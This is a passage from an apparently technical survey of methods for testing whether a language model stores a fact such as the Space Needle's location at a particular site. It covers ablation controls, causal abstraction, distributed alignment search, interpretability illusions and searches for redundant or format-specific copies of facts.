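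Two further controls can help when removal harms both the target fact and others. *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) recommends varying the amount removed and comparing sites whose removal damages the model equally overall. If the site matters specifically for the Seattle fact, gradually reducing its contribution should harm that fact before it harms the others.

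Gong and colleagues built a matched comparison by choosing, from 5,000 random sets of three heads, the 16 that best matched the real set in depth, harm to the task and effect on the model's output. Removing the real set let their method identify the known backup heads with an AUROC of 0.94, while the matched sets averaged 0.40, slightly worse than chance. For the Space Needle, a researcher could choose sites whose removal harms answers to unrelated questions as much as removing the layer 17 site does. If removing those sites lowers the model's score for "Seattle" just as much, the drop at layer 17 is no evidence that the fact depends on that layer in particular.

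## Testing the site by causal abstraction

Removing part of a model can show that an answer depends on that part, but not what the part contributes. Causal abstraction is a framework for testing whether an internal state of the network plays the same role as a variable in a simple algorithm. The researcher changes the variable in the algorithm, makes the matching change in the network, and checks whether both give the same answer. If the state at a site represents the Space Needle's city, replacing it with the state for Rome should make the model answer "Rome" when asked where the tower is, without changing its answer about the tower's height.

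### The algorithm and the mapping

The test starts from a hypothesised algorithm. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, use this one for questions about cities:

1. Read the city's name.
2. Look up its country, continent and language.
3. Return whichever of these the question asks for.

The researcher then maps each variable to part of the network's state. The country might correspond to a few directions in the residual stream at the last token of the city's name. This mapping, also called an alignment, specifies which values of the state stand for France, Italy and so on. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, define the ideal case. An algorithm H is an abstraction of a network N if, for every input x and every intervention i,

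τ(N run on x with i) = H run on τ(x) with τ(i)

Here τ translates the network's states and interventions into the algorithm's. Intervening on the network and then translating the result should give the same state as translating first and then intervening on the algorithm.

Researchers can't try every intervention, so they usually rely on interchange interventions. They run the network on a source prompt, save the mapped state, and insert it while the network processes a different prompt, the base. They do the same with the variable in the algorithm. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of base–source pairs for which the network and the algorithm then give the same answer.

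Mueller and colleagues illustrate this with addition. Suppose a model adds 17 and 25 by carrying a one. The sum 30 + 47 needs no carry, so inserting its carry variable into 17 + 25 changes the algorithm's answer from 42 to 32. If the network uses this algorithm, it should also answer 32 after the matching swap inside it. In Llama-3.1 8B, which got 96% of additions right, the best accuracy for the carry variable was only 65%. In Gemma-2 2B, it was at chance. A model can therefore be good at a task without any sign that it uses the obvious algorithm.

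A high score means little if the algorithm could not have failed the test. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, trained GPT-2 small to add three numbers. An algorithm that computes the whole sum in one step and then outputs it scored perfectly at every layer. One that adds the first two numbers and then adds the third was only partly accurate in the middle layers. For our fact, the equivalent of the one-step algorithm has a single variable, "the answer", and almost any state that affects the output would fit it.

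### Swapping only the country

Suppose we take the country variable from a prompt about Rome and insert it into prompts about Paris. The country should become Italy. The language, latitude and longitude should stay the same, because the algorithm looks them up separately. The model's answers in this table are invented.

| Prompt about Paris | Required answer | Model's answer after the swap | Match |
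|---|---|---|---|
| "Paris is in the country of" | Italy (changed) | Italy | Yes |
| "The nation that Paris belongs to is" | Italy (changed) | Italy | Yes |
| "To see Paris, travel to the country of" | Italy (changed) | France | No |
| "People in Paris speak" | French | Italian | No |
| "The main language of Paris is" | French | French | Yes |
| "The latitude of Paris, in degrees, is" | 49 | 49 | Yes |
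| "The longitude of Paris, in degrees, is" | 2 | 2 | Yes |

Five of the seven answers match, so the interchange intervention accuracy is 71%. This is less impressive than it looks, because a swap that did nothing would match four of the seven, or 57%. The table omits the continent because Paris and Rome are both in Europe, so the answer couldn't reveal an unwanted change. Testing the continent would require a source such as Tokyo.

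Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAVEL*, a benchmark for separating the attributes of an entity, score the two requirements separately:

- Cause is the share of answers about the target attribute that change as they should, here 2/3, or 67%.
- Iso, for isolation, is the share of answers about other attributes that stay the same, averaged over the attributes. Here it is (1/2 + 1 + 1)/3, or 83%.
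- Disentangle is the average of the two, here 75%.

By these definitions, a swap with no effect scores 0% on Cause and 100% on Iso, while a swap that turns Paris into Rome in every respect scores 100% on Cause and 0% on Iso. Both get a Disentangle score of 50%.

The required answers in the two language rows also depend on the algorithm. If the model worked out the language from the country, changing the country to Italy should change the Parisians' language to Italian. A mismatch can therefore mean that the researcher mapped the variable to the wrong state or that the algorithm was wrong.

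### Distributed alignment search

To run the test, a researcher has to find the state that represents the country. Single neurons are often the wrong place to look, and Geiger and colleagues show why with a network that computes "p and q". Its inputs are 1 for true and 0 for false, and it has two hidden units:

h₁ = 0.94p − 0.34q and h₂ = 0.34p + 0.94q

The network answers "true" if h₁ + h₂ exceeds 1.8, which happens only when both inputs are 1. Suppose we start from a base run with p = 0 and q = 1, and replace h₁ with its value from a run where both inputs are 1. If h₁ represented p, the answer should become "true". But h₁ is now 0.60 and h₂ is still 0.94, so the sum is 1.54 and the answer stays "false". The two units are a rotated copy of the inputs. If we rotate them back by 20 degrees, one coordinate is p and the other is q, and every swap of these coordinates gives the right result.

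Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds such a rotation by training. The model's own weights stay fixed throughout.

1. The researcher chooses a site and a number of directions, and starts with random ones.
2. For each pair of prompts, the algorithm supplies the answer that should follow the swap.
3. The researcher swaps the state along the current directions. With a single direction v of length one, the new state is h(base) + (v·h(source) − v·h(base))v, and everything at right angles to v keeps its value.
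4. Gradient descent adjusts the directions to make the required answer more probable.
5. The researcher measures accuracy on pairs that played no part in the training.

A perfect score may not show what the directions represent. Geiger and colleagues trained a language model to judge whether one sentence implies another that differs from it by one word. DAS found a state that matched the variable "the first word entails the second" with 100% accuracy, but closer analysis showed that the state represented the two words separately rather than the relation between them. Similarly, a state that seems to hold the tower's city might hold only the tower's identity, as entity cells seem to. The Iso score helps distinguish the two, because swapping the identity should change the height as well as the city.

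### How well the attributes come apart

RAVEL covers 3,552 cities with six attributes each, as well as Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. Huang and colleagues tested several methods on Llama 2 7B, always swapping the residual stream at the last token of the entity's name. One method uses sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to rewrite an activation as a combination of a few features from a large set. Plain DAS is trained only to change the target attribute. Huang and colleagues added a multi-task version that is also trained to keep the other attributes the same. The table gives Disentangle scores at each method's best layer, averaged over the entity types.

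| Method | Entities not used in fitting | Prompt wordings not used in fitting |
|---|---|---|
| Swapping the whole state | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 48.6% | 46.8% |
| DAS | 56.5% | 57.3% |
| Multi-task DAS | 60.1% | 65.6% |

Doing nothing would score about 50%, so even the best result is modest. Some attributes were much harder to separate than others. Multi-task DAS could change a city's language without changing its continent, but it could not change the country without changing the language, or the latitude without changing the longitude. All five methods that used labelled examples had trouble with the same pairs, which suggests that the difficulty lies in the model rather than in any one method.

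Mueller and colleagues repeated the test for the country, continent and language of cities in newer models, and DAS again did best. It scored 85% for continent, 70% for language and 67% for country at the best layer of Gemma-2 2B, and the scores for Llama-3.1 8B were similar. Half of their prompts required a change, so doing nothing would again score about 50%. Choosing suitable neurons scored 65% for country in Gemma, almost as high as DAS, and sparse autoencoder features scored 56%.

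For the Space Needle, these results suggest choosing control attributes that don't follow from the city, such as the tower's height or the year it opened. If swapping the city to Rome also changes one of these, the swap has probably replaced more than the city. If it changes the country to Italy, the city and country may be inseparable in the model.

### Comparing the site's input with its output

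Like causal tracing, all these scores describe activations, so they don't show which earlier layer wrote the state that the researcher swapped. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes that exact agreement between two models under matching interventions doesn't show where the network represents each variable, so the definition needs an explicit mapping. Even that mapping can't establish where a fact is stored, because it identifies a state, and a storage claim is about weights.

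One way to connect them is to try the swap twice, once on the residual stream just before the candidate MLP and once just after it. At a given token, only the MLP adds to the stream between these points, and its output depends only on its input and weights. If the city can be swapped after the MLP but not before it, the natural explanation is that the MLP's weights supplied the link from the tower to Seattle.

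The swap has to change the city and nothing else, so the tower's height and opening year must stay the same. Replacing the whole input with the Colosseum's state would also produce "Rome", because the MLP would then look up a different landmark. The researcher fits the directions separately at the two points, with the same number of directions and the same training effort at each.

| City can be swapped before the MLP | City can be swapped after it | Most likely reading |
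|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | The MLP adds the city, or converts it into a form that a linear swap can reach |
| Yes | Yes | Earlier layers had already supplied the city |
| No | No | The city arrives later, at another token, or in a form the method can't find |
| Yes | No | The MLP removes the city or changes how the stream represents it |

The clearest published comparison of this kind concerns information from the prompt rather than a stored fact. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-2 small on sentences that mention two people, repeat one name and should end with the other. They looked for a variable that records whether the repeated name came first or second. Swapping it succeeded in about 11% of cases at the input of layer 8, 48% at the output of that layer's attention, and 69% at the output of the whole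 layer. The success rate was about 0% at the MLPs' own inputs and outputs.

Attention at layer 8 therefore adds most of this information to the last token. But each attention head in the layer scored 0% on its own, and the two most important heads together scored below 20%, so a sharp rise across a layer can come from many parts working together. Attention also brings in information from other tokens, so a rise across an attention layer is not evidence that its weights store anything. A rise across an MLP is stronger evidence of storage in its weights, because an MLP receives only the vector at its own position.

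RAVEL reports that in the early layers of Llama 2, the directions multi-task DAS found for a city's country didn't work for new cities. Directions from layer 8 on changed the country fairly reliably, and the Iso score rose from 0.5 to 0.8 between layers 8 and 16. This is what we'd expect if the early layers carry mainly the city's name and later ones add its attributes. But the transition covers many layers, with both attention and MLPs, so it can't support a claim about any one matrix.

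A gradual rise in accuracy would also weaken the claim about layer 17. If accuracy rose from 40% to 46% across that MLP, and by similar amounts across its neighbours, layer 17 would be one of several contributors. If the swap fails before the MLP, that only shows that this method couldn't find the city there. The city might already be present in a form that a linear swap can't transfer, and the MLP might only convert it.

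### Swaps that activate a dormant route

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) raises a more basic objection and argues that a swap along chosen directions can produce the right answer through a route the model doesn't normally use. Its example is a tiny network that copies its input x to its output. The network's three hidden units have the values (x, 0, x), and the output is twice the second unit plus the third. The first unit has no effect on the output and the second is always zero, so the third does the copying.

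When the network runs on 1, we can replace the hidden state's component along the direction (1, 1, 0), scaled to length one, with the component from a run on 5. The hidden state changes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, exactly as in a run on 5. But the third unit, which does the copying, hasn't changed. The swap used the variation in the first unit, which has no effect on the output, to switch on the second, which is normally silent.

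A swap in an MLP's neurons can easily include variation that has no effect on the MLP's output. In GPT-2 small, the MLP's second matrix turns 3,072 neuron activations into 768 numbers, so its null space, the set of changes that leave the output the same, has at least 2,304 dimensions. Makelov and colleagues suggest removing the null-space part of a direction and repeating the swap with what remains. If the effect disappears, it depended on variation in the null space.

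They used DAS to find two directions for the order of the names in the name-completion task, one in the neurons of the layer 8 MLP and one in the residual stream. The table shows how much of the right name's lead over the wrong name disappeared after each swap. A value above 100% means that the wrong name moved ahead on average. Every part of the residual stream is readable by at least one later component, so for the residual stream direction they removed the part that the three main name-copying heads can't read.

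| What they swapped | MLP neurons | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without the ineffective part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole state | −8% | 123.6% |

The residual-stream direction passes both checks, while the MLP direction fails them. The researchers also found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers.

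They then tested facts in GPT-2 XL by swapping activations from a prompt about the Colosseum into one about the Eiffel Tower. At various layers, they found a direction in the MLP neurons along which the swap made the model answer "Rome". The effect vanished when they removed the direction's null-space part or swapped all the neurons. They also showed that in layers 20–35 a ROME edit does nearly the same thing as an intervention along a single direction. Without the null-space part, the rewrite scores of these interventions all fell below 0.001. These results offer a possible mechanism for Hase and colleagues' finding that edits succeed at layers where tracing shows little effect, because an edit can activate a dormant route in almost any MLP.

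Wu and colleagues, who include developers of DAS, reject the word "illusion". They argue that such directions are part of how networks actually represent information, and that a genuine direction can easily have a null-space part. In the tiny network, they apply the check to the unit that does the copying. Swapping from 5 into 1 along that unit gives 5, the correct output, but swapping along only the part outside the null space gives 1.8, so the one direction that everyone considers genuine fails the check.

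That figure depends on leaving the remaining part at its shortened length. If we rescale it to length one, the swap gives the full 5 for both the genuine direction and the misleading one, because both leave a remaining part along the same line. With or without rescaling, the check doesn't distinguish the two directions in this example.

Their criticism of the experiments is stronger. The MLP direction for name order flipped the answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they count as finding nothing. The right name's lead over the wrong one can also halve without changing the answer, for instance when its probability falls from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a partial effect matters because several components usually contribute to the answer, and three such components together could flip it.

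In the experiment on facts, Makelov and colleagues fitted each direction to a single pair of landmarks and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues point out that such a direction may only make the model output "Rome", so the fit is weak evidence of how the model recalls cities. This objection doesn't apply to the name-order experiment, where the test sentences used new names, objects, places and wordings.

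I think the objection by Makelov and colleagues largely stands for storage claims, whatever we call the effect. If the model doesn't use a route in an ordinary run, a swap that depends on that route can't show how the model recalls the fact. The result with random weights is especially strong evidence, because those weights hold no learned information. An MLP could contain two real contributions that normally cancel, but I would be surprised if every MLP with such a direction worked that way. Swapping the residual stream before and after the MLP, instead of the MLP's neurons, avoids much of the problem.

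### Mappings that are too flexible

DAS assumes that a linear change of coordinates is enough to reveal a variable. The definition of causal abstraction contains no such restriction, and Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that the test is uninformative without one. Under fairly mild assumptions, any network that solves a task can be mapped onto any algorithm for that task. The main assumptions are that different inputs always produce different internal states, and that for each possible output, every layer has some state that would lead to it.

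The proof relies on the fact that if every prompt has its own internal state, a flexible enough mapping can label each state with whatever values the algorithm requires, as a lookup table would. After a swap, the mapping can select a state that leads to the required answer. The researcher then credits the network with a computation that the mapping performs.

Sutter and colleagues found that training can produce such mappings in practice. They used reversible neural networks as the mappings and tested them first on small networks for comparing pairs of inputs. The mappings exceeded 80% accuracy even when the small networks had random weights. On the name-completion task, the mappings were nearly perfectly accurate on untrained Pythia language models. The 410-million-parameter Pythia began to learn this task only around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer mapping worked almost perfectly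 at every stage of training.

One reply is to allow only linear mappings. Their accuracy followed the Pythia model's performance much more closely, though it was sometimes higher. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) adds that nobody had yet found a causal variable that a pretrained large language model represents non-linearly. But small recurrent networks have such representations, and a search restricted to linear mappings would tend to miss them in larger models. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how flexible the mappings should be.

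For facts, a better defence is to keep some names out of the mapping's training data and test it on those. When Sutter and colleagues tested their mapping on names it hadn't been trained on, accuracy was low. A mapping fitted without any prompts about the Space Needle can't have memorised where the tower is. If an intervention through that mapping still makes the model place the tower in Rome, or uses the tower's state to make the model place the Colosseum in Seattle, the information must come from the model.

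The same split helps when comparing the stream before and after the MLP. Suppose a researcher fits a flexible mapping to the stream before layer 17, using hundreds of landmarks other than the Space Needle. The mapping may also work for the Space Needle if the stream already contains each landmark's city in a complicated but consistent code. If the stream contains only the landmark's identity, the mapping cannot recover the city of a landmark it was not fitted to. Failure before the MLP and success after it, both on held-out landmarks, would be much better evidence that the weights supplied the fact. Landmarks whose names reveal the city, such as the Seattle Art Museum, should be left out.

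### Controls for a claim about the Space Needle

These arguments lead to a fairly demanding set of controls:

- **Restricted mappings.** The main test should use a linear mapping with few directions, and the researcher should report how accuracy changes as the number grows. In RAVEL, larger sets of directions generally raised Cause and lowered Iso. A gain that appears only with a flexible mapping needs separate support.
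- **Held-out subjects.** The Space Needle and many other landmarks should play no part in the fitting. The researcher should reserve some question wordings as well.
- **Random-weight baselines.** The researcher should repeat the fitting with random weights in the candidate MLP, and again in a wholly untrained model. A checkpoint from just before the model learned the fact is a harder baseline to beat, because it already has most of the machinery for answering questions about landmarks.
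- **Trivial swaps.** Reports should include the scores for changing nothing and for replacing the whole state, along with the same kinds of control facts as a removal test.
- **Matched sites.** The input–output comparison should cover the neighbouring MLPs too, with equal training effort at each.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that swaps on held-out landmarks score 52% before layer 17 and 81% after it, where doing nothing scores 50%. With random weights in the layer, the score after it is 54%. This would be good evidence that the layer's learned weights put the city into the stream, though not that one rank-one part of them does. If the random-weight score were 78%, nearly all of the apparent success would come from the fitting procedure or the rest of the model, and the result would give almost no support to the storage claim. The uncertainty in these percentages also matters, and it depends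 more on the number of independent landmarks than on the number of prompts.

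## Looking for other copies of the fact

A site can pass every test so far without being the only place where the model stores the fact. Showing that only layer 17 stores the Seattle association would also require ruling out copies in all the model's other weights, which no practical search can fully do. This matters most to someone who wants to delete the fact, because the model could still produce the answer from a remaining copy.

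A trained model may store the same fact more than once. Howe and Wingate (2026), in *Language models struggle with compartmentalization*, split ordinary web text among as many as eight "compartments", each with its own set of tokens, so that "apple" in one compartment had nothing visibly in common with "apple" in another. Models with more compartments learned more slowly and ended with a higher loss, as they would if duplicates were using up their capacity. These effects disappeared when all versions of a token started from the same vector, which shows that the models could share what they learned across compartments. Howe and Wingate designed the experiment as a worst case, and a higher loss can't show where any duplicates are, but the result makes duplication a serious possibility.

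### What counts as a second copy

*Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons* (2023) describes an early way to search for copies. Suppose a localisation method has picked out ten neurons for a fact. Suppressing neurons 1 and 2 leaves the answer intact, and so does suppressing neurons 3, 4 and 5, but suppressing all five removes it. The paper would then conclude that each group holds the fact. Ten neurons have 1,024 subsets, and each extra neuron doubles that number, so trying them all soon becomes impossible. *Cracking Factual Knowledge* (2024) adds the requirement that each group be enough to express the fact by itself.

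That requirement distinguishes copies of a fact from a fact spread across several sites with margin to spare. Suppose three sites each add 3 to Seattle's lead over the next city, and the rest of the model contributes −5. The lead is 4. Removing any one site leaves a lead of 1, so each site looks redundant, but keeping only one site gives a lead of −2, and the model answers incorrectly. If each site added 6 instead, any one of them would be enough for the correct answer.

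For the Space Needle, a search for copies could go as follows:

1. Remove the candidate site and ask for the tower's city in every format. If the removal was complete, a right answer means that the model has another source.
2. If the model fails, keep the site out of action and try to recover the answer through other layers, since a dormant copy may not take over by itself.
3. Rerun the search that found the site, once with new random starts and once with the site's weights excluded.
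4. Supply each new site's contribution alone, then remove all the sites together, with control facts for both steps.

The more likely a search is to find a second copy if one exists, the more strongly an empty result supports the claim that the fact is stored in only one place. If there is a 60% chance before the search that a second copy exists, and the search would find it half the time, finding nothing lowers that chance only to 43%.

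### Alternative paths through the layers

Hochman and colleagues looked for different sets of layers that can produce the same answer. They used 2,000 prompts for each of two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, all of which the model completed correctly. One example is "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", with the answer "German". They used two operations on the vectors at the subject's tokens:

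- **Locking** takes these vectors after a chosen layer and feeds them unchanged to every later layer at the same positions. If the model still answers "German", it needed no further processing of the subject there.
- **Isolating** tests a short list of layers. The first layer on the list receives the subject's original token vectors, and each later one receives the output of the one before it. The layers in between receive activations from a prompt about someone else, such as Bill Gates, for whom the answer would be "English".

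Locking shows where the path can end. The search then builds the path from the bottom, skipping as many layers as it can at each jump. In the paper's illustration, jumping straight to layer 5 makes the model answer "English", but jumping to layer 4 works, and the next jump reaches layer 8. The resulting path is minimal, meaning the computation fails if any of its layers is left out.

The researchers looked for an alternative path by repeating the search but letting the path end at any layer. They found one for 80.1% of the facts in Llama and 82.7% in Qwen.

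| Average per path | Llama, primary | Llama, alternative | Qwen, primary | Qwen, alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length, counting the token vectors as a step | 5.91 | 9.47 | 7.97 | 10.47 |
| Layer where the path ends | 4.61 | 13.93 | 7.97 | 18.06 |
| Layers skipped | 0.7 | 6.46 | 2.0 | 10.4 |

Even the primary paths usually needed several layers, which counts against the idea that one layer is enough. These layers were often consecutive in Llama, where only 33.1% of primary paths skipped a layer, compared with 78.6% in Qwen. For about a third of the prompts in each model, joining the start of the primary path to the end of the alternative one still produced the right answer.

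The end of the path was not always enough by itself. When the researchers gave the later layers the finished subject vectors but filled all the earlier layers with the other person's activations, Llama failed on 44.5% of the primary paths and Qwen on 56.05%. Layers partway along a path evidently also send information to later tokens.

Two paths count as different in these results if they differ in a single layer, so both may pass through the layer that holds the fact. The results therefore don't show that 80% of facts have a second copy. A layer can also be necessary because it prepares the subject's vector for a later lookup. The important test of a claim about layer 17 is whether any working path skips that layer.

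Another problem is that both operations act only at the subject's tokens. The model processes the rest of the prompt as usual, so the path may carry only the subject's identity, and the layers at the last token may then supply the answer. Weight-grafting experiments found a route of this kind in fine-tuned models. Hochman and colleagues tested whether the model could reproduce the subject's full name from the vectors along the path, and it could for only 12.9% of primary paths in Llama and 9.1% in Qwen. But a vector can identify Angela Merkel well enough for a lookup even if the model can't reproduce her full name from it.

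The depth of the alternative paths also depends on the procedure. The researchers tried filling the skipped layers with the subject's own earlier state instead of another person's activations. This hardly changed path lengths, but it moved the average end of Llama's alternative paths from layer 13.93 to layer 17.73. An alternative path that ends at layer 14 is therefore poor evidence of a copy at layer 14.

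Hochman and colleagues caution that the model may never use these paths in a normal run, and that the paths could be remnants of training. They searched greedily and under only two limits on where a path could end, so they probably missed some paths. An unused path can still matter if it takes over after an ablation, but it doesn't help explain how the model ordinarily recalls the fact.

### Facts that arrive late in a new format

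Alternatively, the copies may serve different kinds of question. Elhelo and colleagues first looked for signs of this during training. If every format draws on one store, a model that has learned a fact in one format should be able to give it in any other format it has learned. For example, OLMo-3-7B became competent at multiple-choice questions at about step 99,000. If it could already complete "The capital of France is" by then, it should also have been able to pick Paris from four options.

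They tested this prediction on 230 facts in six formats at 105 checkpoints. They excluded pairs of a fact and a format that couldn't test it, such as a fact in the format where it first appeared, which left 1,031 pairs. In 47.9% of these, the fact had not appeared in the new format by the predicted checkpoint. For a model with 32 billion parameters, the figure was 50.3%.

A single store could produce many of these delays. The researchers counted a format as learned once the model reliably answered a quarter of the facts in it, so access to the other three quarters might still have been developing. The direction of the delays also fits this explanation. When the model could already produce a fact in an open format, the fact appeared on time in other formats (except true-or-false questions) in 40–90% of cases, depending on the pair of formats. When it could already pick the fact from a set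 of options, the range was 3–42%. Elhelo and colleagues note that recognising an answer probably takes less knowledge than producing it.

They also tested statistically whether a single store supplied the fact in every format. If it did, they reasoned, the log-probability of the right answer should be the sum of one number for the fact and one for the format. They rejected this additive model at every checkpoint, and by the end of training, departures from it accounted for 23% of the variance.

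But a single store can easily violate that sum. Suppose it gives one fact a score of 4 and another a score of 0, and a harder format subtracts 4 from both. If a logistic function turns scores into probabilities, the stronger fact falls from 0.98 to 0.50 and the weaker one from 0.50 to 0.02. In log-probability, the stronger fact loses 0.7 and the weaker one 3.3. The test therefore rules out one simple model of a shared store, but not shared storage in general.

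### Separate components for each format

In the second half of the study, Elhelo and colleagues looked inside the finished models. They found the format-specific sets of neurons and attention heads mentioned earlier by training a mask for each fact and format. The training favoured small sets that were necessary and sufficient for the answer. To test sufficiency, the researchers replaced the subject with a placeholder such as "xx" and restored only the selected components' saved activity. The training also penalised any effect of the necessity or sufficiency intervention on the same fact in other formats, or on other facts in the same format.

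The researchers then tested each mask on wordings and comparison facts that they had kept out of its training. The drops of 29–89% reported earlier for official languages in OLMo-2-7B, against changes of at most 8% elsewhere, come from these tests. For the same relation and model, restoring the components recovered 69–102% of the accuracy lost when the placeholder replaced the subject. (A figure above 100% means that the model did slightly better than on the original prompt.)

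The pattern held for five relations in three models, and for two of those relations in a model with 27 billion parameters. One exception was official languages in the largest model, where restoring the components for fill-in-the-blank questions also recovered 45% of the lost accuracy on open questions. This suggests that the two types of question share some components.

In the main experiment, masks for the same fact could not overlap because each new mask had to exclude components that earlier masks had selected. The team therefore trained another set of masks without this rule, and they still barely overlapped. On average, the masks for two formats shared 5% of the neurons that either one selected, compared with 0.4% for random sets of neurons from the same layers.

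### Could the search create the separation?

The specificity requirement steers the search towards components that matter in only one format. Switching off a store shared by all formats would harm every format, which the training penalises. Finding format-specific components this way shows that they exist, but failing to find a shared store is no evidence that there isn't one.

Elhelo and colleagues reply that they measured the masks on held-out wordings and facts, with a protocol that didn't depend on the search. This makes it unlikely that the effects are accidents of particular sentences, but it doesn't remove the selection, because the penalty covered every format used in the evaluation. A stronger test would be to leave one format out of the penalty and check whether the mask still spares it. The researchers trained some masks with a penalty for just one other format, but the score they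 report for those masks covers only that format.

The sufficiency results make the masks harder to dismiss, since components whose removal only disrupts one format shouldn't be able to restore the answer. But, as in any restoration test, components in later layers may carry an answer that a shared store supplied earlier.

Repeated runs on the same fact and format would help most. Elhelo and colleagues adapted their method from *Discovering Knowledge-Critical Subnetworks in Pretrained Language Models* (2023), in which Bayazit, Foroutan and colleagues ran such a check. They trained masks over individual weights in GPT-2 small, each targeting a group of 12 to 19 related facts. Removing the selected weights badly damaged the model's predictions for those facts and left others nearly unchanged. Removing further random weights didn't bring the facts back, so the effect was not fragile.

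Three runs on the same facts, differing only in their random seeds, selected largely different weights. Of the weights selected in at least one run, only about 3.7% were selected in all three. The share was 3.6% for three runs that used the same seed but different groups of facts. A small overlap in selected weights therefore did not show that two runs had targeted different facts.

Removing only the weights common to the three runs raised perplexity on the target facts by just 7.9, compared with 379 for a single run's mask and 1,984 for all three masks together. Removing any one of many different sets of weights could break recall, and no single mask included all the weights that supported it. *When BERT Plays the Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning* (2020) similarly found that the BERT attention heads that survived pruning for a given task varied considerably with the random seed.

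Bayazit and colleagues found that masks over whole neurons were more stable, overlapping by 34–44% between seeds, although removing the selected neurons did more harm to other facts. Elhelo and colleagues also selected neurons, along with attention heads, so the figure of 3.7% may not apply to their masks. They don't report repeated runs on the same fact and format, which would be the most important comparison for the 5% overlap between formats. If repeated runs in one format overlapped by 40%, the 5% would be good evidence that the formats rely on different components, but if they also overlapped by 5%, format would not explain the low overlap.

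For future work, Elhelo and colleagues suggest repeating the search on the same fact and format while excluding the components already found. If the search kept finding new sets of components that pass every test, the model would have several sources of the answer even within one format.

### One store with several means of access

Even if the components for each format are stable, they may only connect that format to a shared store. Elhelo and colleagues reply that switching off such a connection should harm every fact in that format, while switching off the shared store should harm the fact in every format. Applying their masks had neither effect.

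This rules out the selected components as a general connection for one format, but they could still be a connection specific to both a fact and a format. The researchers accept this possibility but think it doesn't affect their conclusion, because such a connection already encodes which fact it serves. The difference is crucial for a claim about storage, though, because a component could recognise the Space Needle in a multiple-choice question and give access to a shared store without containing anything about Seattle. The training also penalised masks that harmed several formats, so the absence of such a mask is weak evidence about whether a shared store exists.

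The wording of a question can matter as much as its format. *Knowledge Localization* found phrasing-dependent neurons for 77% of facts in LLaMA3-8B, and for fewer in smaller models (55% in LLaMA2-7B and 42% in GPT-2). Chen and colleagues conclude that for such facts the neurons correspond to the query rather than to the fact, and that attention selects which ones to use. When they suppressed the strongest attention scores for a query, its neurons became less active, while the neurons for its rephrasings barely changed.

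They also erased the neurons for all the phrasings of a fact at once. In LLaMA3-8B, this raised the generalisation score for these facts from 0.04 to 0.40, but the score for leaving unrelated questions alone fell from 0.90 to 0.50, and perplexity roughly doubled. The model may have stopped producing the fact because the erasure removed every copy, or partly because it damaged the model in general. A neuron search that depends on the query can therefore find what look like several copies without showing that any of them holds the object.

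Step-by-step reasoning helps a model answer when the components for the question's format are damaged. Elhelo and colleagues switched off these components in Gemma-2-9B and asked it which country a landmark is in. Accuracy fell by 20–72% when the model answered directly, but by only 12–30% when it reasoned first. They then switched off the components for a different format, choosing for each fact the format that did the most harm. Accuracy fell by at most 8% for direct answers and by 11–31% for answers after reasoning. They take this as evidence that reasoning draws on the encodings for several formats.

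The result is equally consistent with separate stores and with separate routes to the same store. In either case, a model that reasons about a multiple-choice question can write "The Space Needle is in Seattle" and then match that sentence to the options. Choosing the most harmful removal for each fact also inflates both losses somewhat, and a long answer has more chances for error. Calderon and colleagues found a similar benefit without any ablation, where reasoning reduced to 11–12% the share of facts that frontier models failed to recall.

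Some evidence on each side doesn't depend on masks. Jang and colleagues made a failing format work by copying in a state from a successful one, which suggests that different formats can use a shared store. Howe and Wingate trained small models on the same facts written both as biographies and as questions and answers. These models did worse than comparison models whose two formats had separate tokens, which suggests that the formats were competing for capacity instead of sharing what the models had learned. Whether formats share a store may well depend on the model and on how the fact appeared in its training.

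We would learn more by changing what a component contributes than by removing it. If the multiple-choice components hold their own copy of the fact, we should be able to change them so that the model chooses Rome in that format but still completes the sentence with "Seattle". If they only provide access to a shared copy, changing Seattle to Rome at the shared site should change the answer in every format, and the multiple-choice components should work just as well with the new city. The replacement should come from the model's own state for another landmark rather than from ROME-style optimisation.

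### The claims each pattern supports

The table applies when the candidate site has passed the earlier tests for content and specificity, and the researcher has used control facts throughout.

| Pattern | Claim it permits | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Removing the site stops recall in every tested format, and further searches find no other source | The site is a store, and the only one these searches detected | Copies of a kind the searches would miss |
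| Recall survives the site's removal, and a second site can restore it alone | The site is one source of the answer among at least two | Which source the model normally uses |
| A path that bypasses the site works only under intervention | The model can produce the answer without the site | Whether that path plays any part in normal runs |
| Every known path includes the site | All known paths depend on the site | Whether the site supplies the city or prepares the lookup |
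| Repeated searches agree within a format and differ between formats | Recall depends on components specific to each format | Whether these components hold the city or give access to it |
| Repeated searches disagree as much within a format as between formats | Several sets of components can affect the answer | Whether the model organises the fact by format at all |
| Changing the city at one site changes the answer in every format | The tested formats all depend on that site | Whether unused copies still hold the old city |

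## Showing that the stored association is used in reasoning

A site can pass many of the tests so far and still store something narrower than a fact. A model that has often read "the Space Needle in Seattle" may have learned only that "Seattle" tends to follow "the Space Needle in", and changing the site would still change how the model completes that phrase. If the site stores the tower's location, the model should use it whenever a question depends on where the tower is, such as which state it is in or which football team plays in its city.

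### Changing the city and asking what follows

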